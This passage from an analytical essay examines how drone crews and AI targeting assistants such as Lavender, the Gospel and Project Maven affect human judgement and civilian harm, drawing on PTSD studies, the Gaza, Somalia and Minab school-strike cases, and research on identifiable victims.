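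Dave Blair, who flew gunships over Iraq before he moved to Predators, and Karen House, who counselled drone crews, describe "cognitive combat intimacy" in a passage that Lee quotes. This is an attachment to a human target that depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches, not on physical distance. If they are right, a crew in Nevada with a good camera and three weeks to watch will feel closer to a man than an artillery team ten miles away from him.

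Two accounts in Lee's collection show how this intimacy can arise. In one, two men heard a missile coming and one threw himself on top of the other. The sensor operator, who controls the camera, took them for father and son. "They were just men like me," he said. His drive home took 38 minutes, and when he got there someone would hand him a baby. In the other, a sensor operator called Zara watched a fighter vomit with fear after a strike hit his friends. Her crew then received clearance to fire at him too. She thought what his side was doing was horrendous, but said the strike would stay with her forever.

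Neither operator was emotionally distant, and both strikes went ahead. In the first case, recognition came when the missile was already in the air. Zara recognised the man's fear beforehand, but he was still an enemy fighter, and nothing in her account suggests the strike was wrong. Feeling close to a target can change how an operator experiences killing without giving them a reason to stop.

In *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh starts from Aristotle's view that responsibility requires freedom and knowledge, and argues that remote fighters often lack the knowledge. The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a flash and a cloud, but not what the bomb did to people. A screen can make this worse by presenting a person as a dot or an entry on a list. He draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that seeing a vulnerable person's face places a moral demand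 on the viewer, and an operator looking at a dot sees no face. Coeckelbergh adds that software presents the person as a target from the start, rather than just hiding a human being whom the operator would otherwise have seen.

Surveillance can undo some of this distance. Drone crews spend most of their time watching. Over days, they work out who is married to whom and when a man gets up for work, and they begin to see a life like their own. Coeckelbergh calls this "empathic bridging". It partly restores the knowledge that responsibility requires. He compares it to a kind of ethical hacking, because crews come to empathize through cameras that the military bought to help it find and kill people.

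He concedes that empathic bridging does not seem to stop operators from killing, and that it is weaker than the empathy of people who fight at close quarters. He relied on a handful of newspaper and magazine interviews and called for better evidence. Campo's and Lee's interviews have since supported his description of what crews feel. They give less support to his hope that surveillance could become an "anti-killing technology", although Campo's 22 cases are some evidence for it.

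Watching people for a long time makes them vivid to a crew, but the crew can still misunderstand them. The operator who saw a father and son was guessing. A crew guessing in the same way could mistake a man digging a ditch for a man burying a bomb, and might become just as confident of that after watching him for a week.

### Why the illness figures differ

Published estimates of the share of drone crew members with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) mostly fall between about 1% and 6%, and much of the variation comes from how researchers counted. People with PTSD have intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened arousal that persist for more than a month after a traumatic event. We would expect few cases if crews felt nothing, and many if remote killing were as damaging as some press coverage suggests.

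The best-known figures come from US Air Force surveys. In 2010, researchers took paper questionnaires to 670 Predator and Reaper operators and found 5% at high risk of PTSD and about 20% in high distress. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the survey was repeated online with 1,094 operators, 1.57% were at high risk of PTSD and 10.72% were in high distress. But *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) puts PTSD at 4.3% among 1,084 operators. Both 2014 papers report a 49% response rate and describe almost identical groups, so they probably draw on the same survey.

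The two papers scored the answers differently. The questionnaire lists 17 symptoms, each rated from 1 to 5, so totals run from 17 to 85. Forty-seven operators, or 4.3% of the sample, had the pattern that the psychiatric manual of the time required: at least one symptom of intrusion, three of avoidance and two of arousal, all of moderate severity or worse. Only 17 of those 47, or 1.6% of the sample, also reached a total of 50, the usual cut-off for high risk. Both rates were below the 10% to 18% that the researchers cite for troops returning from deployment.

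The researchers suggest that the high-risk share may have fallen after 2010 because the Air Force placed psychologists with security clearances inside drone units. The workforce had also become less experienced. People with more than two years in the job fell from 64% of the 2010 sample to 42% of the later one, and they were 2.6 times as likely as newer colleagues to show the full symptom pattern. If that ratio also held for high scores, the change in experience would explain a fall from 5% to about 4%, and something else must explain the rest. The earlier survey was done on paper with researchers in the room, which may have affected who took part and what they admitted.

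Medical records give lower figures than questionnaires. Otto and Webber, cited by Chappelle and colleagues, found that under 1% of Air Force drone operators had been diagnosed with PTSD and were being treated for it. *Drone Personnel* (2017) reports that about one in 12 of the 709 drone pilots it covered had some kind of mental health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011, and that their rates did not differ significantly from those of pilots of crewed aircraft. Records miss people who never ask for help, and aviators who ask for it may lose permission to fly. Questionnaires reach some of those people, but half of the operators didn't answer, and those who did may have worried that their commanders would see the results.

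Rates of PTSD symptoms also depend on what operators have seen. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) limited its sample to 715 operators who had seen at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 6.15% met the symptom criteria. A survey that included operators who had not seen such an event would probably find a lower rate.

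*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) examined the records of 678,548 enlisted US soldiers. Between 2012 and 2014, doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the 2,856 drone operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for differences such as age, length of service and time since combat, the operators' risk was still 34% lower. They were also 35% less likely to have been screened for the disorder. Among soldiers who had been screened, the operators' scores did not differ significantly from the others' after similar adjustments.

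That result could be good news or a symptom of distancing. Nelson and colleagues think it plausible that repeated exposure through a screen blunts emotion over time. They also suggest that the Army may select resilient people for the job, or that operators hide symptoms to keep working. Their data can't show which explanation is right, and they followed soldiers for only about two and a half years on average, so they would have missed illnesses that appeared later.

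The Israeli study that found no clinical PTSD, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016), is much smaller. It recruited 41 volunteers, some still in training. Twenty-two per cent reported mild depression and 27% scored above the cut-off for anxiety. Only about 30 people completed the main questionnaires on traumatic stress. At the American rate of 4.3%, a group of 30 would contain no cases more than a quarter of the time. Operators with over three years in the job scored twice as high for depression as newer ones, but both averages were within the normal range.

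The great majority of operators report no disorder, and their main complaints have little to do with killing. In the Air Force surveys, they named understaffing, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to have the PTSD symptom pattern, and nearly a third of those without the pattern had trouble sleeping. Lee's interviewees, by contrast, talked mostly about death and serious injury. The two findings are compatible, because the conditions that make a job stressful from week to week can differ from the events a person can't forget.

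### Guilt without danger

People can feel lasting guilt without flashbacks or fear, so a low rate of PTSD does not mean a low rate of moral injury. In a research review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that moral injury is the typical harm of drone work. A soldier who nearly died in an ambush may scan every street for danger, while a drone operator, they suggest, is more likely to go over old decisions again and again. They propose the name "digital moral trauma" for moral injury from acts carried out through a machine.

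The idea fits what Lee's interviewees told him, but the review, by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, is unreliable on the numbers. Nelson and colleagues found PTSD in 3.26% of Army drone operators within 24 months, but Xue and colleagues report their figure as 8.2%. Xue and colleagues also cite the study for differences between crews who strike and crews who only watch, which Nelson and colleagues did not examine. They also say that operators often fall outside the definition of PTSD because nobody is threatening them, but the current American diagnostic manual counts repeated exposure through a screen to the gruesome details of traumatic events if it is part of the person's job.

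None of the surveys above measured moral injury directly. According to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, the US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders a study that will do so among drone and sensor operators and the intelligence staff who support them.

Even a good measure of moral injury would be a poor measure of distance, because an operator may feel no guilt because he is indifferent or because he still thinks his decision was right. One of Lee's interviewees, Timmo, said that he didn't take life easily but was secure in the belief that killing an insurgent might let an allied soldier go home. Someone who thinks like that may have fully considered the man he killed and still not regret killing him.

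### People who see only a list

If Blair and House are right that intimacy depends on how sharp the picture is and how long someone watches, a targeting officer who sees a coordinate, a score and a building type for 40 seconds should feel almost none. This officer resembles the gunners in Grossman's account, who fired at map references without seeing their targets. Lee's reply to Bandura, that British crews were if anything too immersed, holds for people with a live camera but not for this officer.

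Many people, such as imagery analysts, study the same footage as the crews without ever firing, and some of them see terrible things that they can do nothing about. Lee quotes an American military doctor who said that nearly one in five Air Force imagery analysts had witnessed a rape within the past year, and that some had witnessed more than 100 rapes or acts of torture. In Air Force health records from 2003 to 2019, drone pilots had a lower risk of mental illness than most other airmen. The rest of the crew, including the person who keeps the camera on the target, had an average risk overall but a higher risk of PTSD. This fits the idea that seeing the images causes the harm, but pilots also differ from their crews in rank, pay and education.

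The surveys of drone crews covered pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators, but left out the staff who nominate targets or approve them from a summary, whose work an assistant changes most. An analyst who used to watch a compound for a week before nominating it could instead receive a ranked list of compounds with a score for each, and would then lose most of what made Reaper crews feel close to the people they watched. The same software could also bring staff closer to the people in a compound by attaching a short clip of it on an ordinary afternoon.

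Ukraine's operators of small strike drones typically steer the aircraft into the target through its own camera, so they see a face or a vehicle close up for a few seconds before the picture cuts out. They also work near enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them. Figures from crews in Nevada therefore can't be used to describe them. Xue and colleagues report a 21.5% rate of complex PTSD, a more severe form of PTSD, among combat-exposed personnel in Ukraine's armed forces, but that figure isn't specific to drone operators.

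### Would more salience injure operators?

Emotional closeness to the people they strike can harm Reaper crews psychologically, and a design that recreated it for thousands of targeting staff might harm them too. This is a serious objection to the proposal, and some of the evidence supports it. In the 2019 survey by Chappelle and colleagues, the number of events in which bystanders died significantly predicted PTSD symptoms. A sensor operator told Lee that a "clean shot" was fine, but that going back to assess wounded fighters was almost harder to deal with: "We did that to them, and they're suffering now."

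Yet the same evidence gives operators a reason to want better information. If much of the harm to crews comes from bystanders' deaths, an assistant that helps crews avoid killing bystanders protects the crews too. In interviews with 74 American crew members, those who had witnessed civilian casualties were about 1.9 times as likely to report a negative reaction. Neither familiarity with the target nor high-definition video made a significant difference. A sample of 74 could easily miss a moderate effect, but the pattern suggests that knowing about a person harms crew members less than having killed the wrong person.

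The hard case is a strike that kills civilians as everyone expected, because a commander who read beforehand that four children lived next door can't later take comfort in not having known. None of these studies compared operators who expected such deaths with operators who learned of them afterwards, so nobody knows how much emotional harm knowing in advance adds.

The philosopher Kate Devitt, of the University of Queensland, writes that when soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, armed forces tend to blame "bad apples", who meant to do it, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to judge. She adds "cooked apples", good people whom the institution has put in a position where they can't make good decisions. This can happen when software takes over the perceiving, remembering and reasoning while a human remains responsible. That person may become detached, become an extreme moral witness, or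 suffer moral injury. They may also become a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled.

Detachment and injury are thus both hazards of the job, and making people care less is not a good way to prevent injury if it causes detachment. Devitt proposes treating both as matters of workplace health and safety. Her tool for assessing the risks of AI is meant to help gauge how engaged people are in targeting decisions, and to identify when they feel overly responsible for technology that is one part of a complex system. On this view, an analyst who feels nothing about a strike on a family has a problem, and so does one who is consumed by guilt over a software fault that no analyst could have found.

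Devitt also says that people deserve blame only if they understand the situation, can intervene, and are free to decide. A display of residents and children helps an operator meet only the first condition. An operator who doesn't meet the other two can only watch, and powerlessness is a recurring theme in Lee's interviews. A sensor operator called Simmo went back to work 18 hours after helping on a children's outdoor trip and watched a prisoner being beheaded, which he could do nothing to prevent. An intelligence coordinator called Ross saw an explosion kill a US Marine and asked himself what he had missed.

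An assistant that shows operators more about the people at risk should also give them a workable way to ask for time, request another look or refuse. Campo's 22 crew members could do all of this. A page that describes a family in detail above a single "confirm" button, with a queue of targets behind it, would burden operators with that knowledge without giving them control.

Some deaths are also outside the operator's control. Devitt uses the political scientist Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents, deaths that result from how an armed force organises its operations, and deaths that commanders foresee and accept as a military necessity. If the rules allow strikes on homes at night, showing the analyst on shift the children inside puts the emotional weight on someone who didn't write the rules. The officers who wrote them may need the information more.

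Pain is not always an injury, either. Ross told Lee that the Marine's death was never far from his thoughts, and said, "I am glad of that." An employer that tried to remove the memory might take away something he values. The employer might also learn little by asking operators how they feel, because those who know that their commanders track their emotional engagement have the same reason to hide their feelings as those who fear losing permission to fly.

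Devitt's scheme is a proposal, not an experimental result. It would answer the objection only if an armed force could find the middle state and keep people in it.

### Facts before the strike, images after it

The information that improves a decision is needed before a strike, while the images that haunt people mostly come after it. An operator needs to know how many people live in a house, whether any are children, how good the evidence is and what else would stop the threat. None of this has to be gruesome, because nobody has been hurt yet. *The War You Never Leave* (2025), a feature on American drone crews, describes how they must keep watching the target after a strike as bleeding survivors are carried away and bodies are gathered into blankets.

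So an assistant could show operators more before a strike and less after it. Software could sort the footage of a strike, blur the bodies, and send a human reviewer only the frames it can't classify. A separate team could take over the damage assessment, or supervisors could rotate the work so that nobody sees too much of the footage.

The separation can't begin until the missile has landed. The sensor operator has to keep the camera, and sometimes a laser, on the target until impact, and the crew should see a child who walks into the picture in the last ten seconds. After the strike, someone still has to count the dead accurately. The sensor operator who found the wounded hard to look at had gone back because the report needed to be right. Software could spare the reviewer that sight, but if it missed a body under rubble, the record would be wrong.

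Hiding the aftermath would also restore a form of distancing on Bandura's list, the disregard of consequences, and crews would stop learning whether their estimates were accurate. Written reports could preserve much of that lesson, since a crew can read that two people missing from the estimate died without watching a relative find them. If the unit instead divides the footage among more people, each sees less of it, but more people are exposed and each has less reason to feel responsible for the strike. Whether total harm falls depends on how quickly it builds up with repeated exposure, and the surveys don't settle that. The 2019 finding about bystanders suggests only that more events are worse than fewer.

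It is harder to make information vivid enough to affect operators without harming them psychologically. Plain facts may not move anyone. The Belgian cadets in the previous section felt less responsible when a coloured scale showed them the risk to their own side. Footage of children playing outside a house would probably have a stronger effect, and it contains nothing gruesome. But similar footage made Reaper crews feel close to the people they watched and gave the later images their meaning. A crew member who has seen a man with his children every day for three weeks can be troubled by the strike without seeing the body.

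The trade-off is easier for people who work from target lists. They may now see neither the family before a strike nor the bodies afterwards. Telling them who lives in the building would expose them to no gore, and their total exposure would remain far below that of the sensor operators, most of whom report no disorder.

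## What happened to human judgement when armies used AI to choose targets?

Armies publish very little about how their staff use targeting assistants, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous testimony, leaks and outside counts of the dead. It is strongest for three cases: Israel's bombing of Gaza, American strikes in Somalia, and the American missile attack on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Commanders' rules and outdated or crude data explain more of the civilian deaths across these cases than any lack of feeling among operators.

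### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used at least two targeting assistants in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb. Lavender gives nearly every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist who writes for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. His article *A mass assassination factory* (2023) draws on anonymous interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *Lavender* (2024) draws on anonymous interviews with six officers who had served in the war.

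The 2023 interviews are mainly about the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, had already said publicly that intelligence staff used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the machine found 100 a day. "It really is like a factory," one of Abraham's sources said. The source said that officers had no time to study a target in depth and felt judged by how many they produced.

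The same article reports that the army's file on a target gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. One source said that when a three-year-old girl dies at home, it is because somebody in the army decided the attack was worth her death. If this is accurate, Israeli officers already had a basic version of the display that supporters of the proposal want, and the strikes went ahead anyway. Officers could use the number to check that a strike was within the limit on civilian deaths, which somebody else had set.

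Lavender extended this system to individuals. In earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers spent a long time confirming each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it began to target junior members this way too. Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, according to Abraham's sources. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its general use and no longer required officers to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. At that error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake.

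One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. It would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother or son, which one source said happened often.

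In the first weeks, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Kingsley, Odenheimer and colleagues, 2024) separately supports the figure for junior militants. It reported an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike.

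The forecasts of civilian deaths were crude. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five, even if three other families had since taken shelter in it. In earlier operations the army had watched a house to check the number, but Abraham's sources said it had stopped doing this to save time. One source remembered bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

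That seems to conflict with the 2023 claim that the army knew the toll in advance. Probably officers had an estimate for nearly every house, but the estimate was often wrong.

### "The machine did it coldly"

*The machine did it coldly* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), published in the Guardian, includes more of the six officers' testimony about how it felt to use Lavender. One officer said he was only "a stamp of approval". He may have felt like the Belgian cadets, who felt less responsible when a machine recommended a choice. But he may simply have been describing his job correctly, since he could add little if he had 20 seconds and was only checking whether the target was a woman.

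The other officer said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is probably the clearest first-hand description of moral distancing by a targeting assistant, but the officer meant it partly as praise, and trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. An angry officer might be more dangerous to civilians than a detached one, so a design that simply made operators feel more would not obviously have been an improvement for that unit.

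The army denies much of this. In 2024 it said that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an assessment of the expected civilian harm for each one. The army may well have these rules, but its officers may still have spent only 20 seconds on a name. The army could help settle the matter by publishing its review times.

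The Israeli military does not deny using the Gospel. In 2023 its website described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A complete match could result from an excellent machine or from analysts who always agreed with a poor one.

If the testimony is right, policy caused most of the harm in Gaza. Commanders chose to pursue junior members, to bomb them at home, to accept 20 deaths to kill one of them, and to reduce the review to a check of the target's sex. Officers rushed because the list was long, and the bad estimates made some strikes look less deadly than they were. Distancing seems to have made the policy easier to carry out, but an officer who thought hard about each family would have faced the same limits.

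The policy did depend on the software, though. A rule that permits 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant leads to far fewer deaths if analysts have to find each militant by hand.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone video. Google withdrew from it in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines these detections with other intelligence on one screen. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes, Shabibi compared strikes and civilian deaths in the two years before that date with the two years after.

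Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the first period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the second. Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the extra strikes and about 19 to a higher toll per strike.

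The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time, so the rise may not mean that people chose targets less carefully.

The Trump administration's looser rules for strikes are also a strong rival explanation. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted Obama-era rules that required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archive of work by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counts at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in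 Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before. Maven reached Somalia only near the end of Trump's first year.

The rule change also complicates the comparison, because the last nine months of the "before" period already had the looser rules. Comparing only those nine months with the following two years would keep the rules roughly constant but leave few strikes to compare.

Nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. The number of such strikes is classified, and even the military may not always be able to tell which ones they were. In a later case, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Airwars that there was no indication that AI was used in targeting a strike that killed a man called Abdul-Rahman, then said that it could not determine whether AI had been used.

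Early Maven was certainly unreliable in places. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), which Bot Mutiny cites through Shabibi's article, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. The software may have worked better in Somalia, because its developers first trained it on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. His remark suggests a tolerance for mistakes there, but it doesn't show that any particular mistake killed someone.

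Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that it is almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. He claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same gaps in the evidence prevent anyone from showing that it didn't. Without Maven, more or fewer people might have died under the looser rules. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures don't support that either.

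The loosening of the rules is therefore the best-supported cause of the rise in deaths, mainly because it came first and strikes were already increasing. The figures don't cover what operators saw, how long they looked or whether they deferred to the software, so they can't show what happened to human judgement.

### A school on the target list

The Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Satellite images that anyone could obtain showed all these changes. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to Central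 Command, continued to list the building as part of the base.

One American analyst did notice the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry. Government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020, and its automated replacement is years late.

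According to CNN's sources, warnings about old data also reached senior commanders before the attack. Common Dreams reports that two of these sources said the commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they wanted to avoid a long delay to the target lists. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update all the information in time.

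Officers at Central Command then used the outdated entry to create coordinates for a strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school during morning lessons. The principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. A second missile hit that room, and a third followed. It is unclear whether anyone reassessed the target after the first missile or whether the military had programmed all three in advance.

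A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter citing reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Iranian officials say the attack killed more than 175 children and teachers.

The strongest evidence for this account is physical: satellite images, missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. The claim about the database entry comes from unnamed officials and leaks. Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In May, the head of Central Command called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The base was a lawful target, but the school's fence and separate entrances are hard to reconcile with treating it as part of the base.

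The Pentagon has apparently still not published its inquiry, even after the midterm elections of 3 November. According to KEYT, lawmakers say the investigating official submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In July, senators demanded the full report and a concrete plan to prevent a recurrence. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the elections, and it was still unpublished on 23 October.

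### Humans, AI, or both

Many people first suspected that AI was to blame for the school strike. The Maven Smart System supported almost all American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). But less than three weeks after the attack, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. Staff had probably put the compound on a list of fixed targets that the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to identify moving or unknown targets. The analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was probably due to human error.

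This explains well how the error began, and it fits the later reports about the 2019 note and the ignored warnings. But the software may still have passed the error on. Just Security points out that if Maven or a similar tool took in the old label without checking it, it could have given the label "a false aura of analytical confidence". Officials have called an AI error unlikely, but the inquiry that should settle the question is still secret.

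The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting in the Minab strike, but that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). He is probably right, but a human who saw only the old label would have had little reason to reject the target.

O'Connor writes that the administration put an "unprecedented level of faith" in automated systems when it attacked Iran. Former officials told him that the software largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, warned of a risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs" and said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. These judgements concern the whole campaign and don't show that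 anybody trusted Maven over contrary evidence about the school.

Albergotti describes a safeguard that might have worked. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look over each target, and if something seems odd, they can request software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with an old image and an old label has no reason to suspect an error, and so no reason to request the comparison. Running it on every target by default would solve this.

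The other checks had a similar weakness. Target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security notes that a legal review based on the outdated label would not have exposed the mistake. Adding more reviewers therefore does little good if they all rely on the same record.

### Who had the job of noticing

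Congress created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "dramatically scaled back" the office soon after he started the job in 2025, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Specialists in civilian harm can ask questions that a targeting officer under pressure may skip, such as who uses a building now and when someone last checked.

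The database entry had been wrong for years before the cuts, including when the office was at full strength, so the cuts alone do not explain the deaths. More specialists would have made it more likely that somebody caught the mistake, but only if they had looked at this building, had access to current images and had the authority to delay a list that commanders wanted quickly.

Speed mattered less at the last moment than over the preceding weeks. The target was a fixed building, and the military had about a decade to correct its entry. Checking every target on the first day's list would also have been feasible. At one hour per target, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. Albergotti's sources say thousands of people gather intelligence and study satellite images to build such lists. If the commanders really set the warnings aside to avoid delay, the tempo was their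 choice and not a requirement of the software.

That matters legally because armies have a duty to verify targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security agrees that relying on old data about a fixed and easily observed building is hard to reconcile with that duty. It doubts that the strike qualifies as a war crime, which requires intent, and suggests dereliction of duty as a more realistic charge. But the UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

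The immediate cause of the harm at Minab was bad data, which policy had allowed to persist. Nothing public suggests that the officers who prepared the strike cared too little about the pupils, because they don't seem to have known that there were any. Moral distancing may have affected the earlier decision to ignore warnings about old data. Commanders who ignored them could have foreseen that some entries would be wrong and that people might die as a result, though not who or where. It is easier to disregard unknown people who might be harmed by an error somewhere in a long list than a particular class of girls.

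### A display is only as good as its data

If Central Command had already been using the approval screen from the proposal, the screen would probably have shown no children in a building that the database listed as part of a naval base. A conscientious commander who took that information seriously would have approved the strike, perhaps with more confidence than without the screen. Better wording or layout cannot make a school vivid to a commander if the system lists it as a military building.

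Other information could have helped. A current satellite image beside the label would have shown the sports field and the painted walls. The commander would have seen from the date of the last check that the entry was old, and from a link to the 2019 note that somebody had already disputed it. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, which could flag a mismatch for a person to review. Designers should also make "no civilians found" look different from "nobody has checked".

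More accurate estimates of civilian deaths might have stopped some strikes in Gaza by showing that they exceeded the permitted number. But an officer who knew that a strike would kill 15 civilians could still approve it under a rule that allowed 20. A more vivid picture of those 15 people would have helped them only if it had led the officer to refuse or a commander to change the rule.

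## Does showing who would be harmed change what people decide?

Nobody seems to have tested whether seeing details about the people near a target makes an operator less likely to strike it. The closest evidence comes from studies of charity appeals, charts, simulated dilemmas and moral advice. In these studies, pictures and stories have a small effect at best, while advice changes many people's answers. Learning who a victim is can change a decision a great deal, but sometimes toward a choice in which more people die.

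### One girl or three million children

People are often more willing to help one specific person than an anonymous group, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the classic experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2006). They paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi, and some had both.

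People who read only about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read only the statistics gave $1.14. Those who saw both gave $1.43, significantly less than the Rokia group but not significantly more than the statistics group. This result raises doubts about the proposal, whose approval screen would show details about residents beside an estimate of deaths.

Small and colleagues think that calculation weakens sympathy. In another experiment, they had some participants do arithmetic before reading the letter and others give one-word reactions to words such as "baby". The warm-up made no significant difference to what people gave after reading statistics, but those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia roughly half as much. If this applies to targeting, an officer who has spent the morning calculating blast radii would respond less to a photograph. Teaching people that they tend to give more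 to an identified person made their donations more consistent, but only by lowering the average for Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, while donations in response to statistics stayed near $1.20.

Later research casts doubt on the effect. Across 41 comparisons from 22 experiments, the average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in help. Identification increased help mainly for single victims, especially a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for being poor. A register of replications, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments, by Maier and colleagues, and classes it as a failure. In the original experiments, the type of appeal accounted for 6% or 7% of the variation in donations, but Maier and colleagues estimated that it accounted for none, with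 a margin of error that reached only 0.3%.

The original dollar figures are therefore probably far too high as estimates of a photograph's effect. Three other donation experiments are more encouraging for the proposal. In these, psychological distance from the victims made people less willing to help only when the victims were unidentified. If that result holds up, identifying people might cancel some of the effect of distance, even if it adds little when the victims already feel close.

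### Eight children count about as much as one

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the Rokia experiments, has also shown that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. People feel much the same about 300,000 deaths as about 200,000. He calls this psychic numbing, a term the psychiatrist Robert Lifton first used for the lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima.

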